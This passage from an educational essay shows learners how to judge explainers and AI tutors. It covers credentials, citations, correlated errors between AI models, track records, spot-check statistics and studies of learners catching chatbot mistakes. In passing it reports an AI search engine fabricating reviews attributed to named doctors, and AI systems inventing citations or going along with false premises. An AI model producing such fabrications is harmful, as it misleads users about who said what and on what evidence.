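Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement between experts. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A degree in statistics is therefore good evidence that its holder once knew the standard definition of a confidence interval. It is weaker evidence that a video the holder recorded twenty years later is accurate, because no examiner has seen the video. The value of a degree also depends on the field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose 1994 critique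 cast doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, even though their profession considered credentials important.

A credential also has to fit the question. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. A "Dr" presenting a statistics video may have a doctorate in history. An economist is a closer fit, but may have used confidence intervals for years without studying the theory behind them.

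Elizabeth Anderson's 2011 criteria cover more than degrees, though Levy thinks well-funded sceptics can mimic them. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), sets out the criteria in detail. Anderson first ranks people by their access to the evidence and their ability to use it. Laypeople and holders of bogus degrees are at the bottom, followed by people trained in related fields. Active researchers whose peers cite them rank higher, and leaders of the field are at the top.

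She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, plagiarism, misleading statistics or quotations taken out of context. Her last test of the individual is whether they respond to evidence. In her example, a denier of evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. Finally, she says the layperson should find out whether the field has reached a consensus, and suspend judgment if it hasn't.

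Time also reports an objection from the philosopher K. R. Harris, who points out that charlatans can fake open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Real experts sometimes look worse because they refuse to debate cranks.

A learner who wants a textbook definition doesn't need an explainer who places high in Anderson's ranking, since a competent schoolteacher can explain a confidence interval as correctly as a prizewinning researcher. Her test of responsiveness is more useful. If a statistician points out the mistake in the comments under the video, the student can see whether the presenter corrects it, answers the criticism or repeats the claim.

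### How people weigh credentials

Güngör and colleagues ran three studies with American adults. In the first, 208 people rated how relevant 18 attributes were to deciding whether someone was an expert. They rated personal experience, intelligence, moral character and financial incentives as more relevant than education and relevant degrees.

They judged particular people more sensibly. In the second study, 498 participants read short biographies of invented experts on six topics, including nutrition, stock investments and police brutality. The researchers randomly varied seven features of each biography. Long experience researching the topic raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other researchers by 0.41. A famous university added 0.11 and a large public following 0.09, so a relevant degree raised trust about five times as much as a famous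 university.

A relevant degree also led participants to think that the expert had studied the topic for longer and attended a better university, regardless of what the biography said about either. A learner who reasons this way treats one credential as several pieces of evidence of competence.

The third study tested whether these judgments hold despite political disagreement. Its 1,776 participants, who were either pro-choice or pro-life, read about a researcher with a best-selling book on abortion. In one version, the researcher had a medical degree and had worked on the topic since graduating. In the other, the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering, had spent ten years at a consulting company and had taken up the topic only three years before the book. Some participants also learned whether the researcher was pro-choice or pro-life.

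The researcher's views affected trust more than twice as much as the qualifications did, with effect sizes of 0.195 and 0.075 on a measure of how much of the variation in trust each factor accounts for. On a seven-point scale, participants' trust averaged 5.05 for the engineer who shared their views, 4.92 for the doctor whose views they didn't know, and 4.01 for the doctor who disagreed with them. Pro-choice and pro-life participants showed this bias to a similar degree.

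Participants still trusted the better-qualified researcher more at every level of agreement, so credentials mattered, though less than politics. The researchers tested only one topic, which they chose because most people already had opinions about it. They also made the difference in qualifications as large as they could, and a smaller difference would presumably have mattered even less. Few people have political feelings about the definition of a confidence interval, although a student who opposes the new tax might warm to a presenter who also opposes it. Participants in all three studies were asked to accept the credentials as described, so the studies don't show how often people check credentials before relying on them.

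### Invented and borrowed authority

Stéphane Bourgoin, the supposed authority on serial killers, had no diploma and claimed instead to have trained with the FBI. Fuhrer and colleagues list that training among the things he made up. Few French viewers would have known whom to ask to confirm it. A degree from a named university is easier to check because the university keeps a record of it.

Confirming a degree won't expose everyone who is unreliable. Time describes the philosopher Michel Croce's category of "rogue experts", who have real achievements in a field but later spread dubious claims about it. Croce considers them more dangerous than pretenders who never trained. He suggests judging experts by whether their reasons meet the standards of their field and whether they state uncertain claims less firmly than established ones. A beginner can often judge the second more easily than the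 first.

AI systems can attribute invented statements to qualified professionals. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, mention that the AI search engine Perplexity fabricated reviews and attributed them to named medical doctors. A reader who looked up such a doctor might find a genuine licence and still not discover that the review was fake, so the reader also needs to check that the doctor wrote it.

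An AI can also present itself as an expert because its instructions tell it to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) instructed 15 models to answer as experts in Colombian law, and the models' accuracy on 305 multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If an AI tutor introduces itself as a statistics professor, the student learns what role its maker chose, but not how often it is right. An independent audit would be closer to a real qualification.

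### When agreement adds evidence

A student who doubts one explainer will often ask another. Suppose two explainers answer a yes/no question, each is right 80% of the time, and the student has no idea beforehand which answer is correct. If the explainers make mistakes independently, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree 68% of the time, and when they do, the chance that their answer is correct rises from 80% to about 94% (0.64 / 0.68).

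If the second source merely copies the first, it agrees every time, and the chance stays at 80%. Goldman proves the general point with likelihood ratios. For sources X and Y that give the same answer:

strength of the joint evidence = (chance that X gives this answer if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees when X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees when X is wrong)

The first bracket is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The second bracket measures what Y adds. If Y is an independent source, this is also 4, so the product is 16, or odds of 16 to 1. If Y is a copy, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, so the product stays at 4.

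Someone who goes along with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also contributes a ratio of 1, so their agreement is worthless as a second opinion. Many sources are partly independent. If Y copies X half the time and works out the answer independently otherwise, Y agrees in 90% of cases when X is right and in 60% when X is wrong. The second bracket is then 1.5, and their agreement makes the answer 86% likely to be correct.

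| Second source (each source right 80% of the time) | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 94% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independent | 86% |
| Always copies | 80% |

Goldman allows that someone who learns an answer from another person can still add evidence for it by agreeing, provided they examine that person's reasons and would have rejected bad ones. But he warns against assuming by default that two people's views are independent, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person.

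Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, offers a qualified defence of counting experts, though he accepts that it is often a bad idea. He argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to sympathise with Coady is that people don't choose at random whom to follow. A hundred statisticians who teach from the same textbook haven't each derived its definitions, but they would probably have stopped using it if the basic ones were wrong. In Goldman's formula, followers who choose this carefully have a ratio above 1. A beginner should give some weight to their agreement, though far less than to a hundred separate investigations.

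Two sources can also make the same mistake independently. Ten presenters may each arrive at the popular misreading of "95% confidence", but their agreement is still weak evidence, because one presenter is likely to agree with another even when the other is wrong. The philosopher Boaz Miller, whose criteria Time summarises, would give a consensus more credit if the people in it share standards of evidence, draw on several kinds of evidence and come from varied social backgrounds.

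### Asking several AI models

The easiest second opinion today comes from another AI model, but models may be less independent than the competition between their makers suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

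Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A student who consults only the most accurate models may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share a mistake.

The overlap was even higher in the October 2026 test of Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of this overlap reflects problems with the test rather than a shared misunderstanding of the law, since some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models hadn't received, and one contained a misprint.

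Asking several models can protect a student from having picked a poor one, but it does much less to correct a mistake that the good ones share. In a study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right about 75% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting "does not help" because the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, but this is too pessimistic for a user who doesn't know which model is best.

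Evidence on recent leading models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs for which the researchers had a reference answer. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

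effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For these three models, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

This number summarises how much independent information the group provides, but it doesn't predict how often the group's vote will be right. Calculating that directly is more useful to a learner. Suppose two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When they agree on a yes/no question, they are right about 95% of the time. Two equally accurate independent sources that agreed would be right more than 99% of the time. The second model would contradict only about 40% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 92% for an independent source.

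The exact numbers may differ for a tutor, because explaining statistics is a different task from judging which of two responses is better. Other researchers have found similar overlap in other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provides about 2.2 independent votes. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

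Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely downloadable models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the added models were much less accurate. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. A good second source has to be accurate and unlikely to share the first one's mistakes. For the meaning of "95% confidence", a statistics textbook probably does better on both counts than another chatbot.

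Disagreement between models is still useful. If two models give incompatible definitions, at least one is wrong, and the student knows which point to look up. If they agree, the student should be only slightly more confident than after hearing one model.

### What citations do to trust

Many AI tutors now add links to their answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

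Answers without citations scored an average of 7.73 for trust, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for about one in ten of the answers with citations (193 of 1,976), so in most cases the small number alone must have raised their trust.

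Ding and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. In their analysis, having any citation raised trust by 0.39 points and random links lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of only about 0.13. The one direct comparison between random citations and none used only answers whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant difference. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

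Participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. Checking may have disappointed them, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants chose what to check. Those who looked at a random link didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions, which suggests that many didn't notice or didn't mind that the link was irrelevant.

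### How often a citation supports the claim

AI systems sometimes cite web pages that don't exist. Rao and colleagues tested the links that 10 AI systems, most of them from 2025, supplied with their answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% were also missing from the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed.

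A long reference list was not a sign of quality, since the system that gave the most links, 113 per question, also had the highest share of apparently invented ones. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, dead links fell below 1% of the total, so the makers of AI tutors can largely prevent them.

Checking that a working link supports the sentence next to it is harder. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the attached citation supported only 30 to 46% of the claims in chatbots' answers. Some of the other claims were supported by another citation or by a search result that the chatbot hadn't cited. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss that helps explain such mismatches. They examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents and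 found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Asking for exact quotations makes checking quicker. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the relevant sections of medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. The quotes fully supported between 13% and 78% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of them.

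A claim can be true even if the quote given for it is incomplete. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotes supported at least part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37% to 85%. A student who finds that a quote supports only part of a claim should therefore look for the rest in the source before rejecting the answer.

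These percentages also depend on how support is judged. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two automatic checkers to 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises posts on the discussion site Reddit. One checker flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%.

Models without access to documents cite from memory, which is riskier. In the Colombian test, where the models couldn't search the web, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong ones or did not exist. A tutor that names a statistics textbook and a page number from memory may be just as unreliable, and the student has no link to check.

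A real citation can support a claim exactly and still give a false picture of the field. In 1999, South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki defended withholding the drug AZT from pregnant women with HIV by pointing to a large scientific literature on its dangers. Papers critical of the drug did exist, but the sociologist Harry Collins told Time that anyone who searched a medical database could have seen that they were outdated and very rare. For a learner studying a disputed or fast-moving subject, a recent review of the research is a more reliable guide than a single paper.

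### Which to check first

Students should usually check the citation first because it takes the least time. The student can open the link that the tutor gives for its definition of a confidence interval, search the page for the term and read the sentences around it. If the link is dead or the page is about something else, the student should treat the answer as if it had no citation. Other links, however many, shouldn't change that until the student has opened at least one that supports the definition.

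If the page does support the definition, the student no longer has to rely on the tutor for it and can check who wrote the page and whether the author's credentials are relevant to the question. A university statistics department is a good source for a definition, while a marketing company's blog is a poor one even if the author has a doctorate. Confirming a degree with the university is worthwhile only if a lot depends on the answer, such as when choosing a private tutor for a year. If a video gives no references, the student has to start with the presenter's credentials.

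Agreement comes last because telling whether two sources are independent takes the most work. The student should look for a source that an expert has checked and that would probably have avoided the natural misreading, such as a textbook by a different author. If the textbook and the web page give the same definition in different words and with different examples, one is less likely to have copied the other. Consulting three more videos and another chatbot would take longer and add less evidence.

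## Testing the explainer on questions you can check

Relying on a degree or a citation leaves the checking to somebody else, but a student can also look at the explainer's *track record*, meaning its past answers and whether they were right. A track record is hard to fake when the student picks the questions. An explainer that keeps answering them correctly is competent, at least for questions of that kind.

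A novice usually can't tell which answers were right, but Goldman points out that this can change with time. He calls a statement *esoteric* for people who can't judge it and *exoteric* for people who can. The prediction of an eclipse is esoteric to a novice when an expert makes it, but becomes exoteric on the day of the eclipse. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can conclude that this person has some special knowledge or method, without learning any astronomy. Repairs give a quicker test, because a car owner who can't fix an engine can still see whether it starts.

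Guessing could explain a few right answers to yes/no questions, since a guesser gets five in a row right about 3% of the time. But Goldman notes that experts often face questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. Someone guessing a whole number from 0 to 999 would need about a thousand tries, on average, to get even one right.

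Goldman also uses track records to support other cues. If people with proven records train others, their pupils probably have similar knowledge, so a novice has reason to value degrees. He admits that novices can seldom get the records they need. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research two rival expert witnesses. An AI tutor is much easier to test, because it will answer as many questions as the student wants to ask.

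### Short records and luck

A tutor that answers 80% of questions correctly has a 33% chance of getting five in a row right, while one that answers 95% correctly has a 77% chance. The better tutor is therefore only 2.4 times as likely to get five in a row right, but it is 31 times as likely to get twenty in a row right, so twenty correct answers are much stronger evidence that a learner has the better tutor.

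Huang's *Track Records* uses a simulation to show what can happen when a whole community relies on short records. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they toss the coin once, predict the next toss and see how accurate everyone's predictions have been so far. In one version, they form their opinions from their own tosses alone, while in the other, most of them also take into account the opinions of those who have predicted best so far.

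Listening to the best performers made the scientists less accurate on average. The early leaders were often just lucky, and their mistakes spread before the records became informative. By then, opinions were so similar that it was hard to tell good scientists from bad ones by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 predictions before listening to anyone, and less when half of them chose at random whom to listen to.

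Other formal results are more encouraging. Gerhard Schurz recommends imitating the best performer so far, or a weighted mixture of the best performers, and Herrmann (2022) argues that political decisions should weight experts by their past success. In a simulation by Bruner and Holman, agents gradually learned whom to consult, and the unreliable ones ended up relying on the reliable ones. Huang suggests that the agents succeeded partly because they learned slowly, which left time for track records to become informative.

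The statistics student is more like the complete novices Schurz and Herrmann study than like Huang's scientists, who all investigate the same question and influence one another. A student who tests a tutor privately doesn't change the tutor's answers. Huang's warning applies more to a class in which everyone adopts the same tutor because it did well in the first week.

### How young children use past accuracy

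Preschool children already use track records to decide whom to believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which two people name familiar objects and one of them is always wrong. The children then tend to believe the other person about unfamiliar objects. Like any novice, they have to use questions they can check to decide whom to believe on questions they can't.

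Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested whether children would believe a confident speaker who had been wrong before. They showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half the children first heard one woman confidently make four false statements, such as that whales live in the ground, while the other hesitantly gave the right answers. The women then disagreed about four unfamiliar animals, and the children said which answer they believed.

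Children who knew nothing of the women's records sided with the confident one 59% of the time, compared with 41% for children who had heard her mistakes. Among the children who had heard her mistakes, the younger half sided with her 49% of the time and the older half 32%. Most of the younger children remembered who had been right, so forgetting doesn't explain why they gave her record so little weight.

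Children also consider a robot's accuracy. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, found that three-year-olds trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they thought the robots had minds. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), five-year-olds preferred learning from a competent robot to learning from an incompetent human, while three-year-olds trusted both equally. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) reported that five-year-olds relied on accurate robots even when the robots could only gesture and showed few signs of a mind. The three-year-olds noticed accuracy but hesitated to choose a competent robot over an incompetent human.

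Younger children may be more forgiving of people than of machines. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. The younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an equally inaccurate robot, but the older children did not.

The ability to judge an explainer by its accuracy doesn't necessarily improve with age. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues compared 168 children aged four to seven with 168 adults in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*. The older children trusted robots less than the younger children or the adults did, and became more sceptical when robots made mistakes. Most of these experiments used explainers that were always right or always wrong, which are far easier to judge than a tutor that is right 95% of the time.

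### Why checking can be easier than finding

A student can sometimes test a tutor's answer immediately, without waiting for a predicted event such as an eclipse. In some subjects, checking an answer takes much less knowledge than finding it. Few beginners could solve x³ − 5x² − 11x − 21 = 0, but if the tutor says that x = 7, a beginner can work out that 343 − 245 − 77 − 21 is 0. The check shows that 7 is a solution, though not that it is the only one.

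The student can also run a computer program to see whether it works. They should try it on several inputs with known results, including awkward ones, because the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment tended to pass simple tests.

A learner can test a general rule on a small case. Suppose a tutor says that the chance of rolling at least one six is the number of rolls divided by six. The rule is right for one roll, but for six rolls it gives 100%, and anyone who has played a board game knows that six rolls don't guarantee a six.

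The student can check the meaning of "95% confidence" in a similar way, by using a spreadsheet or a short program to simulate 1,000 polls of about 1,000 people each. The student sets true support for the tax at 47% and counts how many of the resulting intervals contain that figure. About 950 will, which matches the tutor's definition. Around a dozen intervals will run from roughly 48% to 54%. None of these contains 47%, although under the presenter's reading each would have a 95% chance of containing it.

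A learner can check an explainer's mathematical proofs with a program called a proof checker. Nguyen remarks in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that to an outsider a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. A proof checker such as Lean can tell them apart, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof has to be written in the checker's own language, and someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the learner thinks it means, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

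### Subjects with few such checks

Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can see whether its experts succeed, and *subtle* if only an expert can. Axe-throwing is obvious, because a novice can hand someone an axe, point to a target and see whether they hit it. Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. For example, they can't assess particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see that reactors work.

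Nguyen calls a subtle field a *cognitive island* if no obvious field depends on it. Only someone who already has expertise in such a field can recognise that expertise in others. His likeliest examples are morality and the appreciation of art. People with poor judgment in these fields tend to choose bad advisers, who make their judgment worse. He adds that isolation is a matter of degree, so a subject that is not a complete island can still be hard for an outsider to test.

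Most school subjects mix questions that a beginner can check with questions that a beginner can't:

| What the explainer provides | How a beginner can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to an equation | Substitute it back | Other solutions |
| Computer program | Run it on inputs with known results | Inputs that nobody tried |
| General rule or formula | Try a small case | Errors that appear only in other cases |
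| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem |
| Historical date or quotation | Look it up in a reliable source | A one-sided choice of facts |
| Explanation of why a war began | No quick check; compare several historians | Mistakes or biases that the historians share |
| Interpretation of a poem | See whether the quoted lines are really there | Whether the reading is a good one |
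| Career advice | Wait for the result | What would have happened otherwise |

A history student who tests a tutor on dates and finds no mistakes has only limited reason to trust the tutor's account of why the First World War broke out. Advice is hard to judge even after following it. Someone who takes a tutor's advice to study law and enjoys the career will never know whether medicine would have been better.

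### What a clean spot check proves

A *spot check* tests a small sample of an explainer's answers against a source that the learner can rely on. Suppose the tutor gets all of them right. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The student can ask how high p could be before a clean result became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

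95% upper limit on the error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Questions checked, all answered correctly | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 15 or more questions, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same result. To cut the limit from 18% to 5%, a student has to check four times as many answers. One wrong answer in 15 raises the limit from 18% to 28%.

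This upper limit is one end of a confidence interval. It means that a tutor with an error rate above 18% would pass all 15 checks less than 5% of the time. Reading it as a 95% chance that the error rate is below 18% would repeat the video presenter's mistake. To work out how likely the tutor is to be good, the student also needs the odds that it was good before the test. A tutor that is wrong 2% of the time passes 15 checks 74% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds of having that tutor, rather than one that is wrong 18% of the time, by about 15.

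The formula assumes that the questions are independent. A student may learn little more about the tutor from fifteen versions of the same problem with slightly different numbers than from one. The student should also decide before starting how many questions to ask, because stopping after a run of correct answers can make the tutor look better than it is.

Most importantly, this limit on the tutor's error rate applies only to the kind of question the student sampled. Skill at one task is weaker evidence of skill at another in an AI than in a person, so a student who has seen the tutor calculate sixty averages correctly still can't put a limit on how often it misreads graphs.

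An explainer can also fail at one kind of task and still be competent at another. In *AI just keeps guessing* (2025), children solved visual puzzles and compared their solutions with an AI's. They enjoyed beating it, and one girl joked that "AI would have gone out at the first question". Although puzzles like these are a good way to show children that an AI can be wrong, they are a poor test of whether it knows statistics.

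An AI tutor's clean record can also go out of date suddenly, because the company may replace the underlying model while keeping the same name and appearance. The new model may well be better on average, but it can still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. After an update, the student should repeat part of the test, starting with the kinds of question that matter most. The maker's published error rates can also help if they apply to the current model, since they may be based on far more questions than a student could check.

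### Why to write the score down

People can misjudge an AI's competence even when they see whether its answers are right. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant and saw the correct answer each time. They still changed their opinion of the assistant only about half as much as they should have, and carried part of that opinion into the next task.

Suppose a student expects a tutor to be right 80% of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if the tutor had already answered eight out of ten questions correctly. If the tutor's first answer is wrong, the student should lower the estimate to 8 out of 11, or 73%. A student who adjusts half as much would lower it to 76%. If the tutor gets only three of the first ten answers right, the estimate should be 11 out of 20, or 55%, but a student who adjusts half as much would still expect about 68%.

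Participants carried their impression of the assistant from one task to the next. Once the researchers controlled for that impression, the assistant's actual score in the previous task had no further measurable effect on what people expected next. Initial estimates of its accuracy also varied considerably, and were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who thought the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often.

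Biswas and colleagues suggest that AI systems could display a running count of verified answers. A student can keep one on paper, with a separate line for each kind of question, because people easily merge their results into a single verdict. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Even after seeing 60 results, only 55% of the people who worked with the chatbot-like AI chose that policy, compared with 73% of those who worked with the "black box".

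### A twenty-minute test of a statistics tutor

The statistics student has twenty minutes, an AI tutor and a textbook with worked solutions. The student spends the first two minutes choosing eight problems from the chapters the class is about to study. Taking every fifth problem is better than picking ones that look interesting, because it keeps the student from favouring easy ones. At least two problems should require choosing a method that suits the data.

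The student spends the next eleven minutes on the eight problems, giving the tutor each question without the solution and comparing its answer with the book's. One problem might be to find the 95% confidence interval when 52% of 400 people support a tax. The answer is 47.1 to 56.9 percent. The tutor's training data may include well-known textbook problems, so the student should change the numbers in a couple of the eight. With 1,600 people instead of 400, the interval should be half as wide, from about 49.6 to 54.4 percent. The student can check this with the method in the book.

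In the next three minutes, the student asks a question with a false premise, taken from the textbook's warnings about common mistakes. An example is "Why do 95% of the incomes in a sample fall inside the 95% confidence interval for the average income?" They usually don't, because the interval estimates the average, not the range of individual incomes. A bad tutor will invent a reason instead of pointing this out, as a good one would. A tutor that objected to everything would also pass, so the student adds a question with a true premise, such as why the interval gets narrower as the sample grows.

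In three more minutes, the student can ask one question in two ways. The student first asks what "95% confidence" means. Then, in a new conversation so that the tutor can't see its earlier answer, the student asks whether a poll result of 48 to 54 percent means there is a 95% chance that the true figure is in that range. The student uses the last minute to write down the results, the date and, if the tutor displays it, the name of the model.

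| Result | What the student should change |
|---|---|
| All eight problems right | Use the tutor for similar problems, but keep checking answers that matter; the 95% upper limit on its error rate is still 31% |
| One problem wrong | Rule out a misprint in the book or a typing error, then try three more problems of that kind; if the mistake was real, the upper limit is 47% |
| Several problems of one kind wrong | Stop relying on the tutor for that kind, whatever its total score |
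| False premise corrected, true premise accepted | Trust the tutor slightly more to notice the student's own misunderstandings |
| False premise accepted | Ask neutral questions ("Is it true that...?") and look up any assumption built into a question |
| The two answers contradict each other | Treat the topic as unreliable and learn it from the textbook |
| The two answers agree | Change very little, since the tutor could make the same mistake twice |

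These are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested this routine on learners. It can detect a tutor that is often wrong on ordinary problems, but it will usually miss one that is wrong 2% of the time, because such a tutor gets all eight problems right in 85% of tests. The routine includes only one false premise, so a pass on that part is weak evidence, but a tutor that accepts the premise does sometimes go along with a mistake.

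The most tempting mistake is to check the explainer's answers against one's own opinion. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people lower their opinion of a source after it makes an unexpected claim. This is often sensible, as when a stranger says that the earth is flat. In a simple model from the paper, a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin.

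Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that the presenter's reading of "95% confidence" is right, and gives each explainer a 50% chance of being reliable. By this model, if the student considers each explainer separately, hearing the presenter's claim raises the presenter's chance of being reliable to 62%, and hearing the tutor contradict it lowers the tutor's chance to 29%. The student has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief and now trusts the wrong explainer. The student can avoid this by writing down the textbook's definition before reading the tutor's answer, then checking the answer against it.

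## How often learners catch an AI tutor's mistakes

A student can test a tutor against a textbook because the textbook has the right answers. In an ordinary lesson, the student asks the tutor because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to check the tutor's answer against and can miss a mistake.

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how well learners cope with a chatbot's mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics being taught, and placed it in an online course like those on Coursera. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting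 problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from the university where Li works, says learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also damaged learners' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but a gap of at least 30 percentage points is very large.

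Surveys and interviews suggested several reasons why so few people reported errors. Some participants checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already believed, which doesn't help someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li thinks its eloquent, confident answers encouraged this. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later tried to reduce the problem by making answers shorter and less certain. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

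Learners who had used chatbots less, and those whose first language wasn't English, were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and learners with little prior knowledge of statistics. The groups differ, which suggests that failing to report an error is not the same as being misled by it.

A rough calculation supports this. If learners who believed an error always got the problem wrong, and everyone else did as well as the group without errors, the fall in accuracy would mean that the errors misled 50 to 62% of learners, not 85%. The true share would be higher if some misled learners still got the right answer. Some of the learners who weren't misled may have noticed a problem without pressing the button, or relied on the textbook instead.

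### Children who can do the sum

Primary school pupils did better in an experiment with a robot maths tutor. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 (aged roughly 7 to 10) work with Pepper, a humanoid robot that used ChatGPT. Most pupils could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever their year group. Those who answered the maths questions correctly were better at spotting the robot's mistakes.

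A child who can already do a sum can compare answers with the robot, but someone learning a new topic can't. Li draws a similar conclusion from the statistics experiment, and suggests that teachers might keep chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introduce them later for revision. That would protect beginners, but it would also deny many of them the tutor when they most want help.

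In a classroom study, *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) gave 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pupils had taken only six lessons in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor could see their screens and talked them through tasks such as making a cartoon cat walk in a square.

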